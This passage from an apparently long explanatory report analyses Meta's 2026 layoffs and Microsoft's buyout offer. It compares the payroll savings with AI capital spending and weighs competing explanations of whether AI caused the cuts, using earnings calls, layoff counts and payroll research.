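The drawback of buyouts is that the wrong people may accept them. Moran expected them to attract underperformers who fear dismissal, but also people confident of finding another good job, whom an employer would often rather keep. Google tried to deal with this in 2025 by telling staff who were performing well and enjoying their work that it hoped they would refuse its buyout. Microsoft's new stock rules could also help, since they let managers offer more to people they want to keep.

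The way Microsoft decided who could take the buyout also makes it less convincing that the company was simply replacing workers with AI. Eligibility depended on age and length of service, which have little to do with whether AI can do someone's job. A programmer and a lawyer with the same age and service would both qualify, even if AI could do much more of the programmer's work. A company that had identified jobs for AI to take over would be more likely to choose those jobs directly, as it can in a layoff.

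The offer fits better with an attempt to save money on experienced staff. Moran, an outside lawyer with no apparent knowledge of Microsoft's plans, thought the company needed the jobs these people were doing, but "maybe at prices that are too high". Warren thought the buyout looked like a way to avoid a bigger round of layoffs before the new financial year began in July. AI could still have mattered indirectly. If it had made Microsoft's staff more productive in general, the company might have needed fewer people without much caring which ones left.

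## April 29, 2026: could the job cuts pay for the AI spending?

Gale told Meta's staff that the layoffs would help "offset" the company's investments. Six days later, on April 29, Meta and Microsoft reported their January to March results and gave new spending forecasts, so anyone could compare the likely savings with the spending.

### Higher profits and higher spending forecasts

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $56.3 billion, up 33% from a year earlier, and operating income of $22.9 billion, up 30%. Its net income of $26.8 billion included a one-time tax benefit of $8.0 billion. Without that benefit, net income would have been $18.7 billion, about 13% more than a year before.

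Meta raised its forecast of 2026 capital expenditure from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion because it expected to pay more for components and, to a lesser extent, to spend more on data centers. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg singled out the price of memory chips. Most of the extra $10 billion would therefore buy the same equipment at a higher price. The middle of the new range, $135 billion, was 87% more than Meta spent in 2025, and by the autumn Meta had raised the bottom of the range to that figure, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*.

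Microsoft (2026) reported revenue of $82.9 billion (up 18%), operating income of $38.4 billion (up 20%), and net income of $31.8 billion (up 23%). Hood, its finance chief, forecast capital expenditure of roughly $190 billion, including about $25 billion from higher component prices.

The $190 billion covers calendar year 2026, according to Microsoft's (2026) transcript of the call. The year is easy to mistake because Microsoft's fiscal years end in June and Hood discussed the next fiscal year a moment later. The quarterly figures fit the calendar year. Microsoft spent $31.9 billion from January to March and expected to spend more than $40 billion from April to June, which leaves up to $118 billion for the second half. Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, made a similar calculation on the call and got $120 billion.

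The forecast includes finance leases, which the $64.6 billion for fiscal 2025 leaves out. The increase is therefore somewhat smaller than the difference between the two figures, though still very large.

### What Li and Hood said about staff

Meta ended March with 1% fewer employees than in December. Li told investors that cuts in some functions had outweighed hiring in infrastructure and in the teams that bring in revenue. She said Meta was making the May layoffs because a "leaner operating model" would let it move more quickly and help to "offset the substantial investments we're making".

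Youssef Squali, an analyst at Truist Securities, then asked how much of the 10% cut came from efficiencies due to AI and how much from "the need to stay fit". Li didn't give a breakdown. She said Meta didn't really know what its optimal size would be, because AI was advancing so rapidly. Meta was inclined to use AI tools to build more products than before, she said, but it was also investing heavily in infrastructure and wanted to operate efficiently.

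Her answer gives little support to the explanation that AI is replacing workers. She could easily have told investors that AI had made a tenth of Meta's jobs unnecessary, and many would have been glad to hear it. She may have held back because staff were listening and still didn't know who would lose their jobs. Zuckerberg came closer to saying it on the same call. He described one or two people building in a week what had once taken dozens of people months, and said Meta was streamlining its teams "so they aren't bigger than they need to be".

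Hood said Microsoft's headcount had fallen over the past year and would fall again in the fiscal year starting in July. She put this down to "pace and agility". She still expected operating expenses to grow by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage that year, because Microsoft was spending more on computing, data and talent for AI research and development.

CFO Dive (2026) described both companies as increasing AI investment while tightening control of headcount. Only Li said that savings on headcount would help pay for the AI investment.

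### The savings beside a year of capital expenditure

If each employee costs Meta $400,000 a year, laying off 8,000 people saves $3.2 billion a year, or 2.4% of $135 billion. Closing 6,000 open roles avoids another $2.4 billion a year. The table shows the same calculation at $300,000 and $500,000 per employee.

| Assumed yearly cost per employee | Saved by 8,000 layoffs | Avoided by closing 6,000 roles | Layoffs as a share of $135 billion | Layoffs and closed roles as a share |
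|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| $400,000 | $3.2 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| $500,000 | $4.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 3.0% | 5.2% |

The middle assumption is close to what Meta pays. Meta (2026) disclosed in its annual proxy statement that its median employee other than Zuckerberg received $388,200 in 2025. That figure covers salary, bonus and stock awards but leaves out costs such as payroll tax and office space. The average is probably higher than the median because Meta pays some AI researchers so much. But Meta may have laid off people who earned less than the median.

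Analysts' estimates fall in the same range. In March, after Reuters reported a possible cut of 20%, or about 16,000 jobs, JPMorgan estimated savings of up to $6 billion a year ($375,000 per job) and Bank of America up to $8 billion ($500,000 per job), according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta layoffs could save up to $8B*. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg is poised to finish what Jack Dorsey started* that Mark Shmulik, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, expected savings of $5–8 billion in 2027. The investment bank Evercore ISI estimated that the 8,000 layoffs Meta went on to announce would save about $3 billion a year, or $375,000 per job, according to the financial news site AllMind.

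The closed roles deserve less weight than the layoffs, because nobody held those jobs and Meta might never have filled all 6,000.

The savings in 2026 were also much smaller than those for a full year. At $400,000 each, the people who left on May 20 would have cost Meta about $2.0 billion over the rest of the year. Meta (2026) recorded severance costs of $1.18 billion for the May cuts, leaving a saving of about $0.8 billion, or 0.6% of $135 billion. The saving would be slightly smaller if some people stayed on the payroll after May 20.

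Job cuts could not have paid for spending on this scale. Meta's capital expenditure was due to rise by about $63 billion in 2026. At $400,000 per employee, its workforce of 77,986 cost about $31 billion a year, so dismissing everyone would have covered only half of the increase. The $10 billion Meta added to its forecast on April 29 was about three times the yearly saving from the layoffs.

Microsoft's savings would cover an even smaller share of its spending. If all 8,750 eligible employees took the buyout, and each cost the same $400,000 a year, Microsoft would save $3.5 billion a year, or 1.8% of $190 billion. If half took it, the share would be 0.9%. Microsoft also expected a one-time charge of about $900 million for the program.

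Revenue growth was paying for far more of the AI spending than the job cuts could. Meta's revenue for the quarter was $14.0 billion higher than a year earlier, while its costs were $8.7 billion higher. The 8,000 layoffs would save $0.8 billion per quarter.

### The savings beside depreciation

A fair objection to the 2.4% figure is that it compares a yearly saving with equipment that Meta buys once and uses for several years. Meta spreads the cost of most servers and network equipment over five and a half years. If the whole $135 billion went on such equipment, depreciation would be about $24.5 billion a year, and the $3.2 billion saved on pay would cover 13% of it. Including the closed roles would raise that to 23%.

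The job cuts would not pay for the spending even over the full life of the equipment. In five and a half years, 8,000 layoffs save $17.6 billion, which is 13% of $135 billion.

Meta spends money on more than servers. At the end of 2025 its property and equipment had cost it $233.7 billion, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. Servers and network equipment made up $98.0 billion of that, buildings $55.6 billion and unfinished construction $50.5 billion. Buildings last much longer than servers, and depreciation on a data center doesn't begin until it is ready for use.

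Meta didn't break down its 2026 spending by how long the assets would last, but Hood said roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's capital expenditure that quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly chips. If Meta's split was the same, and the remaining third lasted 25 years on average, the yearly charge on $135 billion would be about $18 billion, and the layoffs would cover about 18% of it. The 25 years is a guess, but changing it would have little effect on the result, because servers account for nearly all of the charge.

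These higher percentages are based on a single round of purchases, but Meta keeps buying equipment. If it spent $135 billion on servers every year, each year's purchases would add another $24.5 billion to the annual charge until the oldest servers were written off.

| Year of spending $135 billion on servers | Depreciation that year | Share covered by saving $3.2 billion on pay |
|---|---|---|
| First | $24.5 billion | 13% |
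| Second | $49 billion | 6.5% |
| Third | $74 billion | 4.3% |
| Sixth and later | $135 billion | 2.4% |

The 13% figure is a reasonable guide to the first year or so, but 2.4% is more accurate for a company that keeps spending at this rate. Li gave investors no reason to expect a pause. She said Meta had continued to underestimate how much computing it would need, though it could bring capacity online more slowly or spend less in later years if it ended up with too much.

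Depreciation also depends on how long Meta assumes its servers will last. The longer lifetime it adopted in 2025 added $1.00 to that year's earnings per share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The change lowered the year's costs by $2.92 billion, nearly as much as laying off 8,000 people would.

### Why small savings can still matter to profit

Meta expected total expenses of $162–169 billion in 2026, the same range it had given in January. It had spent $33.4 billion in the first quarter, so its expenses would have to average $43–45 billion in each of the other three, about a third more. It had also promised investors higher operating income than in 2025. The layoffs would save only about $0.8 billion a quarter, but the expected rise in costs gave Meta a reason to look for savings wherever it could.

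Somewhat oddly, Meta left its expense forecast unchanged when it raised its capital expenditure forecast and confirmed the layoffs. It may have included the layoffs in the expense forecast from the start, since its executives drew up Project OT in January. But the forecast could have stayed the same even if it hadn't, because its range is $7 billion wide and both changes are much smaller. An extra $10 billion of equipment adds less than $2 billion to depreciation in its first year, and the layoffs would save less than that in 2026 after severance.

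Bank of America thought in March that job cuts were necessary for Meta to meet its operating income target. It estimated that the larger cut then under discussion would save $7–8 billion. AllMind's *Wall Street gets more bullish on Meta after layoffs report* cites $45 billion of expense growth, and the cut Meta announced would save about 7% of that in a full year. "Necessary" seems too strong after the April results, because first-quarter operating income alone was $5.3 billion higher than a year earlier, although the more expensive quarters were yet to come.

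JPMorgan's analysts said the savings wouldn't make "as big of a dent" in Meta's total expenses. They also estimated that a 20% cut would add $2.00, or about 6%, to their 2027 forecast of $31.50 in earnings per share. The same saving is a larger share of profit than of revenue or capital expenditure because profit is smaller. A 10% cut would raise earnings per share by around 3%.

Shmulik expected Meta to put the savings into AI infrastructure instead of returning them to shareholders. That would still raise profit for a while. If Meta moves $3.2 billion from wages to servers, it spends the same amount of cash, but only about $0.6 billion of the servers' cost counts against profit in the first year, so reported costs for that year fall by about $2.6 billion. If Meta does this every year, depreciation on the servers builds up and the advantage shrinks until it is gone by the sixth year.

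Microsoft's results show how limiting operating expenses can protect profit. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services, fell to 68%, largely because of AI infrastructure. But its operating margin, which also accounts for spending on research, sales and administration, rose slightly to 46% because revenue grew 18% while operating expenses grew only 9%. Lower headcount probably helped, although Hood didn't say by how much.

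### Cash, commitments and investors

Meta's cash was under more pressure than its profit. Its operations generated $32.2 billion in the first quarter, and it spent $19.8 billion of that on capital expenditure, leaving free cash flow of $12.4 billion. For capital expenditure to reach $135 billion for the year, it would have to average $38 billion in each remaining quarter, about $6 billion more than operations had generated in the first. Free cash flow would then turn negative unless operating cash flow grew.

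Layoffs would close only a small part of this gap. They would save less than $0.8 billion a quarter in cash, because some of each employee's pay is stock. If half of the $400,000 is stock, operating cash flow would rise by $0.4 billion a quarter.

Meta had much bigger sources of cash than the layoffs. It bought back no shares in the first quarter of 2026, after spending $12.8 billion on buybacks in the same quarter of 2025. That change freed about four times as much money in three months as the layoffs would save in a year. Meta also held $81.2 billion in cash and securities, so it didn't need the layoffs to pay for its servers, at least in 2026.

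A weaker argument holds up better, which is that payroll is one of the few large costs Meta can still reduce quickly. Meta was taking on obligations that it couldn't easily escape if its advertising business slowed. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to Meta's accounts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists $237.7 billion of contractual commitments that Meta couldn't cancel and another $182.9 billion of leases that hadn't started yet. Li said that cloud contracts and infrastructure purchases had added $107 billion to the contractual commitments in that quarter alone. Some of the cloud contracts will count as operating expenses, so capital expenditure understates what Meta is spending on AI.

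Zuckerberg told staff on April 30 that Meta had "two major cost centers", computing infrastructure and people, and that investing more in one left less capital for the other, according to Hiru News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blames layoffs on capital spending*. But Meta was spending more on both. Its expense for stock awards rose 45% in a year, from $4.1 billion a quarter to $6.0 billion, while headcount rose 1%. Li said technical hires, particularly AI specialists, had driven the growth in pay. The extra $1.9 billion a quarter is more than twice what the layoffs would save, so the cuts only partly offset the cost of paying other employees more.

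Pleasing investors may have been another reason for the cuts. Meta's revenue per employee had risen 85% in three years, and Wall Street had come to see layoffs as a sign that technology companies were serious about efficiency, according to Axios' *Meta's efficiency skyrockets, but Wall Street still wary* (2026). Meta's shares rose 2.3% on the first trading day after Reuters reported the possible 20% cut. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought cutting so many jobs while spending more on AI "signals a broader shift", and kept their $1,000 price target, about 60% above the market price.

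The layoffs didn't reassure investors for long. Meta's shares fell more than 6% in after-hours trading on April 29, according to WTOP's *Meta beats revenue expectations, boosts capital spending forecast for 2026* (2026). Gerut's *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast* (2026) linked investors' reaction to the higher spending forecast.

Zuckerberg's answers probably didn't reassure investors. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked what he was watching to make sure the investment earned a healthy return, and Zuckerberg called it "a very technical question". He said Meta would build good products, get them to billions of people and then make money from the products, but had no "very precise plan" for how each product would grow. Hood could point to $627 billion of contracted revenue that Microsoft had yet to deliver. Even so, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein told her that investors were a bit nervous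 because capital expenditure was growing so much faster than revenue.

AllMind suggested that layoffs "may improve optics more than economics", and that the market might punish Meta if the savings looked small compared with the spending. The fall in Meta's shares on April 29 fits that view only loosely. Investors already knew about the layoffs, which Meta had confirmed six days earlier, and the shares might have fallen further without the layoffs.

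## The dispute that followed: did AI cause the cuts?

In April, Meta told staff that its layoffs would help offset its investments, and Microsoft gave almost no reason for its buyout offer. Analysts, academics and reporters argued about AI's part in both, and by the end of spring they had five explanations. AI might already be doing the work. The companies might want the money for AI spending. Managers might be cutting jobs early because they expected AI to do the work later. The companies might still be reversing years of heavy hiring. Or AI might be a flattering label for ordinary cost-cutting.

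More than one of these can be true at once, and a good part of the quarrel was about what people meant by "cause".

### Two meanings of "caused by AI"

"AI caused the layoffs" could mean that a company cut jobs to help pay for AI, or that AI now does the work of the people who left. Suppose an airline lays off 100 cabin crew to help pay for new planes. It would have kept them if it weren't buying the planes, but the planes can't do their work, so the remaining crew have more to do. If the airline had bought machines that serve meals, the machines would be doing the work of the crew who left.

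Andy Challenger is an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. In the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for April, he said that whether or not individual jobs are being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is". In his view, AI can lead a company to cut a job even if AI doesn't take over the work.

Meta's spending on AI was reason enough for the cuts if the company would have made them while building the same data centers, even with AI tools that were useless for the work. Replacement was reason enough if Meta would have made the same cuts with tools that worked just as well but no data centers to build. Both reasons may have been sufficient on their own, or neither.

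News coverage often switched between the funding and replacement explanations. Wealth Professional's *Big tech is cutting more jobs to pay for AI* (2026) gives the funding explanation in its headline, but opens by saying that AI lets companies "do more with far fewer people", which is the replacement explanation. Small (2026) wrote in Entrepreneur magazine's *For the First Time, Microsoft Is Offering Voluntary Retirement* that Meta was cutting jobs to offset AI investments, and three sentences later that tech companies were betting AI could replace staff.

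The cause of the cuts matters to people who work elsewhere. If Meta cut jobs to help fund its data centers, its layoffs are weak evidence about jobs at an insurance company, because few companies spend enough on data centers to strain their payroll budgets. If AI was doing the work of Meta's programmers, it could do the same for an insurer that merely buys the tools. Jobs cut to save money might also return when spending slows, but jobs that AI has taken over probably wouldn't.

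### What each explanation predicts

The five explanations lead to different expectations about who leaves and what happens afterwards.

| Explanation | Which jobs go | Does the company refill them? | What happens to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Jobs made up of tasks AI handles well, such as coding or customer support | No | Holds steady or rises at once |
| The cuts fund AI spending | Expensive or low-priority jobs, whether or not AI can do them | Not while spending stays high, though it may hire for AI work | Falls where people leave, unless the company drops that work |
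| Managers expect AI to do the work later | Jobs that managers think AI will soon handle | Yes, if AI disappoints them | Dips, or staff work harder, until the tools improve |
| The cuts reverse over-hiring | Jobs in teams that grew too much | No | Barely changes |
| AI washing | Jobs the company would have cut anyway | Depends on the real reason | Depends on the real reason |

If output held steady with fewer people, AI could have replaced the workers who left, or the companies could have over-hired. To tell these apart, it helps to know which jobs were cut and what the remaining staff were doing with AI.

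Six days after the announcements, Kai Riemer, a professor of information technology, and his colleague Sandra Peter proposed a simpler test in the University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026). They wrote that the case for useful AI would look good if the companies hired people with different skills, redesigned their work and became more capable, but that "the cynics were right" if the companies kept the payroll savings.

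Hiring is worth watching, but it doesn't separate the explanations very well. A company whose AI did the work would have no reason to hire, so it would also keep the savings. And a company that cut jobs to fund data centers might still hire AI specialists with some of the money.

### Does AI already do the work?

Wedbush analyst Dan Ives came closest to attributing Meta's cuts to AI, telling investors that the company's strategy was to use AI to "automate tasks that once required large teams" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Meta had been promoting internal tools for writing code, producing marketing copy and handling customer support, so if AI caused the cuts, we would expect jobs in those areas to have gone first.

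Ives' note adds limited evidence because it closely follows Zuckerberg's January remark about individuals finishing projects that once took big teams, and describing a strategy doesn't establish that it has worked. Meta's earlier cuts in 2026 also fit the AI explanation poorly. They removed about 2,200 jobs across Reality Labs and recruiting, according to The Next Web (2026), and Meta was also reducing the Reality Labs budget by 30%. A company that is shrinking its hardware division and hiring less needs fewer people in both areas, regardless of what its software can do.

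Riemer and Peter accepted that AI was having a real effect on programming, where tasks are well defined and results are easy to check. They argued that most professional work is messier, with vague briefs, competing interests and results that are hard to verify. This is a good objection to assuming that a gain in coding extends to a whole company, though it weakens as AI improves at the messier work.

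They also made an argument that supports the explanation that AI replaced workers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had claimed that AI made the company's engineering 10% faster, and they thought this "could tally" with the cuts, which were 7–10% of the total workforce at most of the companies they discussed. The arithmetic is roughly right, since 91 people who each produce 10% more can do the work of 100.

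The match is probably a coincidence, though. Pichai's figure covers only engineers, whereas Meta was cutting a tenth of the whole company. Meta reported a 30% gain for its engineers, which would have allowed it to cut 23% of them. Microsoft's figure doesn't match, because the 7% was only the share of US employees who could take the buyout.

Replacement is a weaker explanation for Microsoft in general, because the company offered the buyout by age and length of service, whatever the job.

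### Do the cuts pay for AI?

The people at Meta best placed to know supported the funding explanation, since Gale and Li both used the word "offset". The Next Web called Meta's layoffs during the advertising downturn of 2022 and 2023 "defensive" and the new ones "offensive". On this reading, Meta was shifting money toward something it wanted, and no shortage was forcing it to.

The layoffs would save the equivalent of about 2.4% of a year's capital expenditure, too little to pay for the data centers. Meta therefore didn't need the money from these jobs, but it may still have wanted it. People often cut small costs to make a large purchase easier to justify, particularly to whoever oversees the budget.

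Meta was under more pressure than most companies to justify its AI spending. eWeek's *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Spending Spree Puts Meta Jobs Under Pressure* points out that Meta has no dedicated cloud business, unlike Google's parent, Alphabet, so investors can't easily see what its spending earns. Microsoft rents out computing power through its cloud service, Azure, whose revenue had risen 40% in a year. CFO Dive put Microsoft's AI business at an annual rate of $37 billion, up 123%. Microsoft could point to these sales when investors doubted its AI spending, so it had less reason to cut jobs to reassure them.

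That doesn't rule out a financial motive for the buyout. Moran, the employment lawyer, told Munis that buyouts were becoming more popular because businesses were deciding they needed fewer employees, and she cited both AI and financial pressure. But she was describing employers in general, and Microsoft declined to comment on its offer.

If the funding explanation is right, expensive jobs should go first. Microsoft's buyout fits this fairly well, since long-serving staff tend to earn more. In April this was hard to check at Meta, because the company hadn't yet told anyone whose jobs would go.

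### Did managers cut in expectation of AI?

Riemer and Peter thought this view had the most merit. They argued that technology leaders believe AI will change how companies build software but don't know exactly how. In their account, leaders therefore create pressure by cutting staff, expecting the remaining employees to produce as much as before, and leaving teams to work out how AI can help.

Managers might cut jobs early because they think AI tools will soon be good enough, or they might cut them so that the shortage of people makes the remaining staff learn the tools. In the first case, cuts should be deepest where managers expect the most from AI. An even 10% cut across many departments would be less surprising in the second case, because that pressure could work almost anywhere.

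Meta fits both ideas. Li had told investors that the company didn't know its optimal size because AI was advancing so fast, which would be odd if AI had already made a known set of jobs unnecessary. In May, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, said the company was "building towards" a vision in which "our agents primarily do the work", according to Semafor. Project OT, which became public in August, is stronger evidence for this explanation than anything outsiders had in spring, because its teams were to rely on agents that Meta didn't yet have.

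A company that cuts jobs in anticipation of AI tools risks the tools not arriving in time. Black Enterprise's *AI Layoffs Surge Across Big Tech* (2026) reported survey research suggesting that many companies weren't seeing stronger returns despite large cuts. Such research helps in judging whether cutting early was wise, but it provides almost no evidence on whether managers cut jobs because of what they expected from AI, since they may have expected better returns than they got.

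The evidence at Microsoft is limited. Hood expected headcount to keep falling in the next fiscal year, and Coleman wrote about "simplifying", but neither tied this to what AI would be able to do. A buyout is also an imprecise way to apply pressure, because the volunteers might all come from one team and none from another, and the company can't know which teams will shrink until employees decide.

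### Were the companies still reversing over-hiring?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who joined Facebook's board in 2008, made this argument bluntly at the end of March, after the first leak about Meta's layoffs but before either company's announcement. *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 2026) reports his view that companies are 75% overstaffed and that AI is the "silver bullet excuse" for removing people. He was talking about companies in general.

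Taken literally, 75% overstaffing at Meta would mean it needed about 44,600 of its 77,986 employees, almost exactly the number it had at the end of 2019. Laying off 8,000 people would remove only about a quarter of the supposed excess.

Headcount gives the over-hiring explanation some support. In March 2026, even after two rounds of mass layoffs, Meta still had 74% more employees than at the end of 2019. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog (2026) put Snap, the owner of Snapchat, 65% above its pre-pandemic level. But a company that has grown needs more people, and Meta's revenue per employee had risen 85% in three years. The increase in headcount since 2019 therefore isn't enough to show that Meta had too many people.

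The timing also counts against pandemic over-hiring as an explanation for Meta's 2026 cuts. Meta cut 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023 and then chose to hire again. If it was overstaffed in 2026, the cause was probably either the newer hiring or projects it no longer wanted.

At Microsoft, the terms of the offer count against this explanation. An employee's age and years of service had to add up to at least 70. Someone who joined in mid-2021, during the hiring boom, had about five years of service by mid-2026 and would have had to be 65 to qualify. So the offer excluded nearly everyone Microsoft hired in the boom. It could still reduce a headcount that managers thought was too high, but mostly by removing people who had joined long before the boom.

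Ives blamed over-hiring for Microsoft's layoffs in July 2025 and, less than a year later, attributed Meta's to automation. The two explanations are compatible, since they concern different companies at different times, but the difference between them is a reason not to look for a single explanation of "the tech layoffs".

Layoffs had risen markedly in what the US Labor Department calls the information industry, which includes software developers, but Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that hiring there had risen too. If companies were only cutting surplus staff, hiring should have stayed low, so some of them seem to have been replacing one kind of worker with another.

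### Was it AI washing?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the term "AI washing" for companies blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The term describes only what a company tells people, so the actual reason for the layoffs always has to be explained separately.

Riemer and Peter suggested that Meta "may just be repackaging earlier failures" as gains from AI. In March the company had announced that it would close Horizon Worlds, its virtual-reality platform, by June, and its Reality Labs division had employed 15,000 people in January. They noted that nobody outside Meta yet knew which jobs were going.

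Companies do have a reason to mention AI. Block's shares jumped the day after it cited AI and cut nearly 4,000 jobs. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* reports that shares in the sneaker maker Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a shift to AI. Meta's own shares had gone up almost every time it announced job cuts, according to Semafor, but April 23 was an exception.

The accusation of AI washing is hard to apply to these two announcements, because neither Gale's memo nor the quoted parts of Coleman's mentioned AI. Riemer and Peter put both companies in a group that was "evoking AI without outright blaming it". Zuckerberg had encouraged the idea in January, and a company can benefit from an impression that other people create. Still, the case is much weaker than it would be against Block, whose chief executive said openly that AI would replace many of the staff he was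 cutting. The accusation fits Microsoft worst, because in July the company denied that AI was replacing the roles it eliminated.

Companies that sell AI also have reasons to play down its effect on jobs, so their silence about AI is weak evidence that it didn't contribute to the cuts. By May, audiences were booing graduation speakers who mentioned AI, and Semafor thought the subject was becoming an issue in the midterm elections. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog warned that AI's image as a "job killer" was adding to local opposition to data centers, which both Meta and Microsoft needed to build.

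Gale's statement about offsetting investments deserves more weight than most corporate explanations because it was unflattering to Meta. Telling people that they may lose their jobs to help pay for something else was bound to anger them, and Meta could have found a more attractive excuse if it had wanted one.

### Counts of job cuts attributed to AI

Many people turned to national figures to settle the argument. The best known come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason the employer gives.

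In February, the blog Econbrowser (2026) reported that employers had attributed only 4.5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. Including every cut they attributed to a "technological update" would raise the share to just 6.2%. The blog also said that AI was probably just beginning to affect the labor market, and AI's share of announced cuts rose sharply within weeks.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
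|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January–March 2026 | 27,645 | 13% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June–July 2026 | about 25,000 | 32% |
| August–October 2026 | about 8,700 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

The May figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026). The June to October figures are differences between running totals, so they would be slightly off if the firm revised earlier months. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives the total for January to July. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives the AI count for November and a total of 142,393 for the first eleven months. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives 692,510 cuts for all reasons through November, so AI's share for those eleven months was 21%.

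A few big announcements probably dominate the monthly counts, so the totals change with what those employers choose to say. These figures are unlikely to measure what AI can do, because they fell between August and October, and the tools didn't get worse in August and recover in November.

The classification of Meta's layoffs alone could have made a large difference to AI's share of the April cuts. The April report doesn't name the employers behind each reason, and Gale's wording could have put Meta under either AI or cost-cutting. If the firm counted 8,000 Meta jobs under AI that month, AI's total without them would have been about 13,500 cuts, or 16%, and company closings (14,782 cuts) would have been the leading reason. If the firm counted them under another reason, moving them to AI would have raised AI's share to 35%.

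Microsoft's offer probably isn't in the AI total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas has a separate category for buyouts, which had 9,295 cuts in April and about 360 in the previous three months combined. Microsoft's 8,750 eligible employees would account for nearly all of April's figure. If they were counted there, Challenger treated every eligible employee as an announced job cut before any of them had seen the terms.

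Some cuts in the count are also years away. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said in November that it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Andy Challenger said November was different because consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Their statements are better evidence that AI is replacing workers than similar statements from Meta would be, since these companies spend far less than Meta on data centers. But they were mostly describing plans, so their statements fit at least as well with the explanation that companies are cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do in the future.

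Challenger said in the May report that AI "isn't yet the jobpocalypse some predicted", but stressed that companies were already acting on it. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, rejected the idea that AI was already displacing large numbers of people, telling Human Resources Director that there was no sign of it in the labor data. The two statements are compatible because Challenger was counting the reasons employers gave, while Magrini was describing what had happened to jobs.

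### What payroll data show

In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the most detailed study of jobs themselves. They used anonymous records from ADP, a large US payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, and compared employment in each group before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

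Employment after that date rose about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The paper therefore found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap had been 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

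Two further findings point toward AI. The declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and less where they use it to assist their own work. The gap also remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in the tech industry can't fully explain it. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring of young workers in the US and the UK.

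Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their results descriptive and write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is responsible for the employment gap among young workers. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces that discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration.

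An earlier analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, tracked how quickly the mix of occupations was changing across the economy and how long people from AI-exposed jobs stayed unemployed. Neither measure suggested a large disruption. "It just doesn't seem like there's major macroeconomic effects here," Martha Gimbel, the lab's director, told Fortune (2026) in February. Her conclusion predates the spring layoffs, but the Stanford data through June are consistent with it for workers as a whole.

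### Why national data can't settle one company's motive

These results don't show whether AI replaced workers at Meta or Microsoft. A national average could stay flat even if a few companies replaced thousands of people. Even if Meta were in the ADP sample, 8,000 jobs would be only about 0.2% of it. Evidence that AI was replacing workers elsewhere wouldn't show that it caused these cuts either, because a company can lay people off for other reasons.

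The Stanford results also differ from what happened at these companies. The gap for young workers came mostly from reduced hiring, with little increase in the rate at which people left. Meta's 6,000 closed roles resemble that more than its 8,000 layoffs do, although Meta hadn't announced how many of those roles were for young people. Microsoft's buyout looks like the opposite of the national pattern because it was for older, long-serving staff, for whom the researchers found no gap.

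A more basic problem is that studies of this kind can hardly detect job cuts made to fund AI. As Brookings describes them, they check whether employment trends correlate with an occupation's exposure to AI or with how much people use AI in it. That is a sensible way to look for workers being replaced by AI, but a company that needs money for servers can also cut jobs that AI cannot do. The researchers would then count those losses in low-exposure occupations, which would make AI's apparent effect on employment smaller.

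## May 20, 2026: Meta's layoff day and who lost their jobs

A list of the jobs being cut might show why Meta was cutting them, which national statistics couldn't. Meta didn't give its staff a list in April, and they waited 27 days for emails about their own jobs. Outsiders got a partial breakdown in June from notices that US law required Meta to file.

### The wait and the emails

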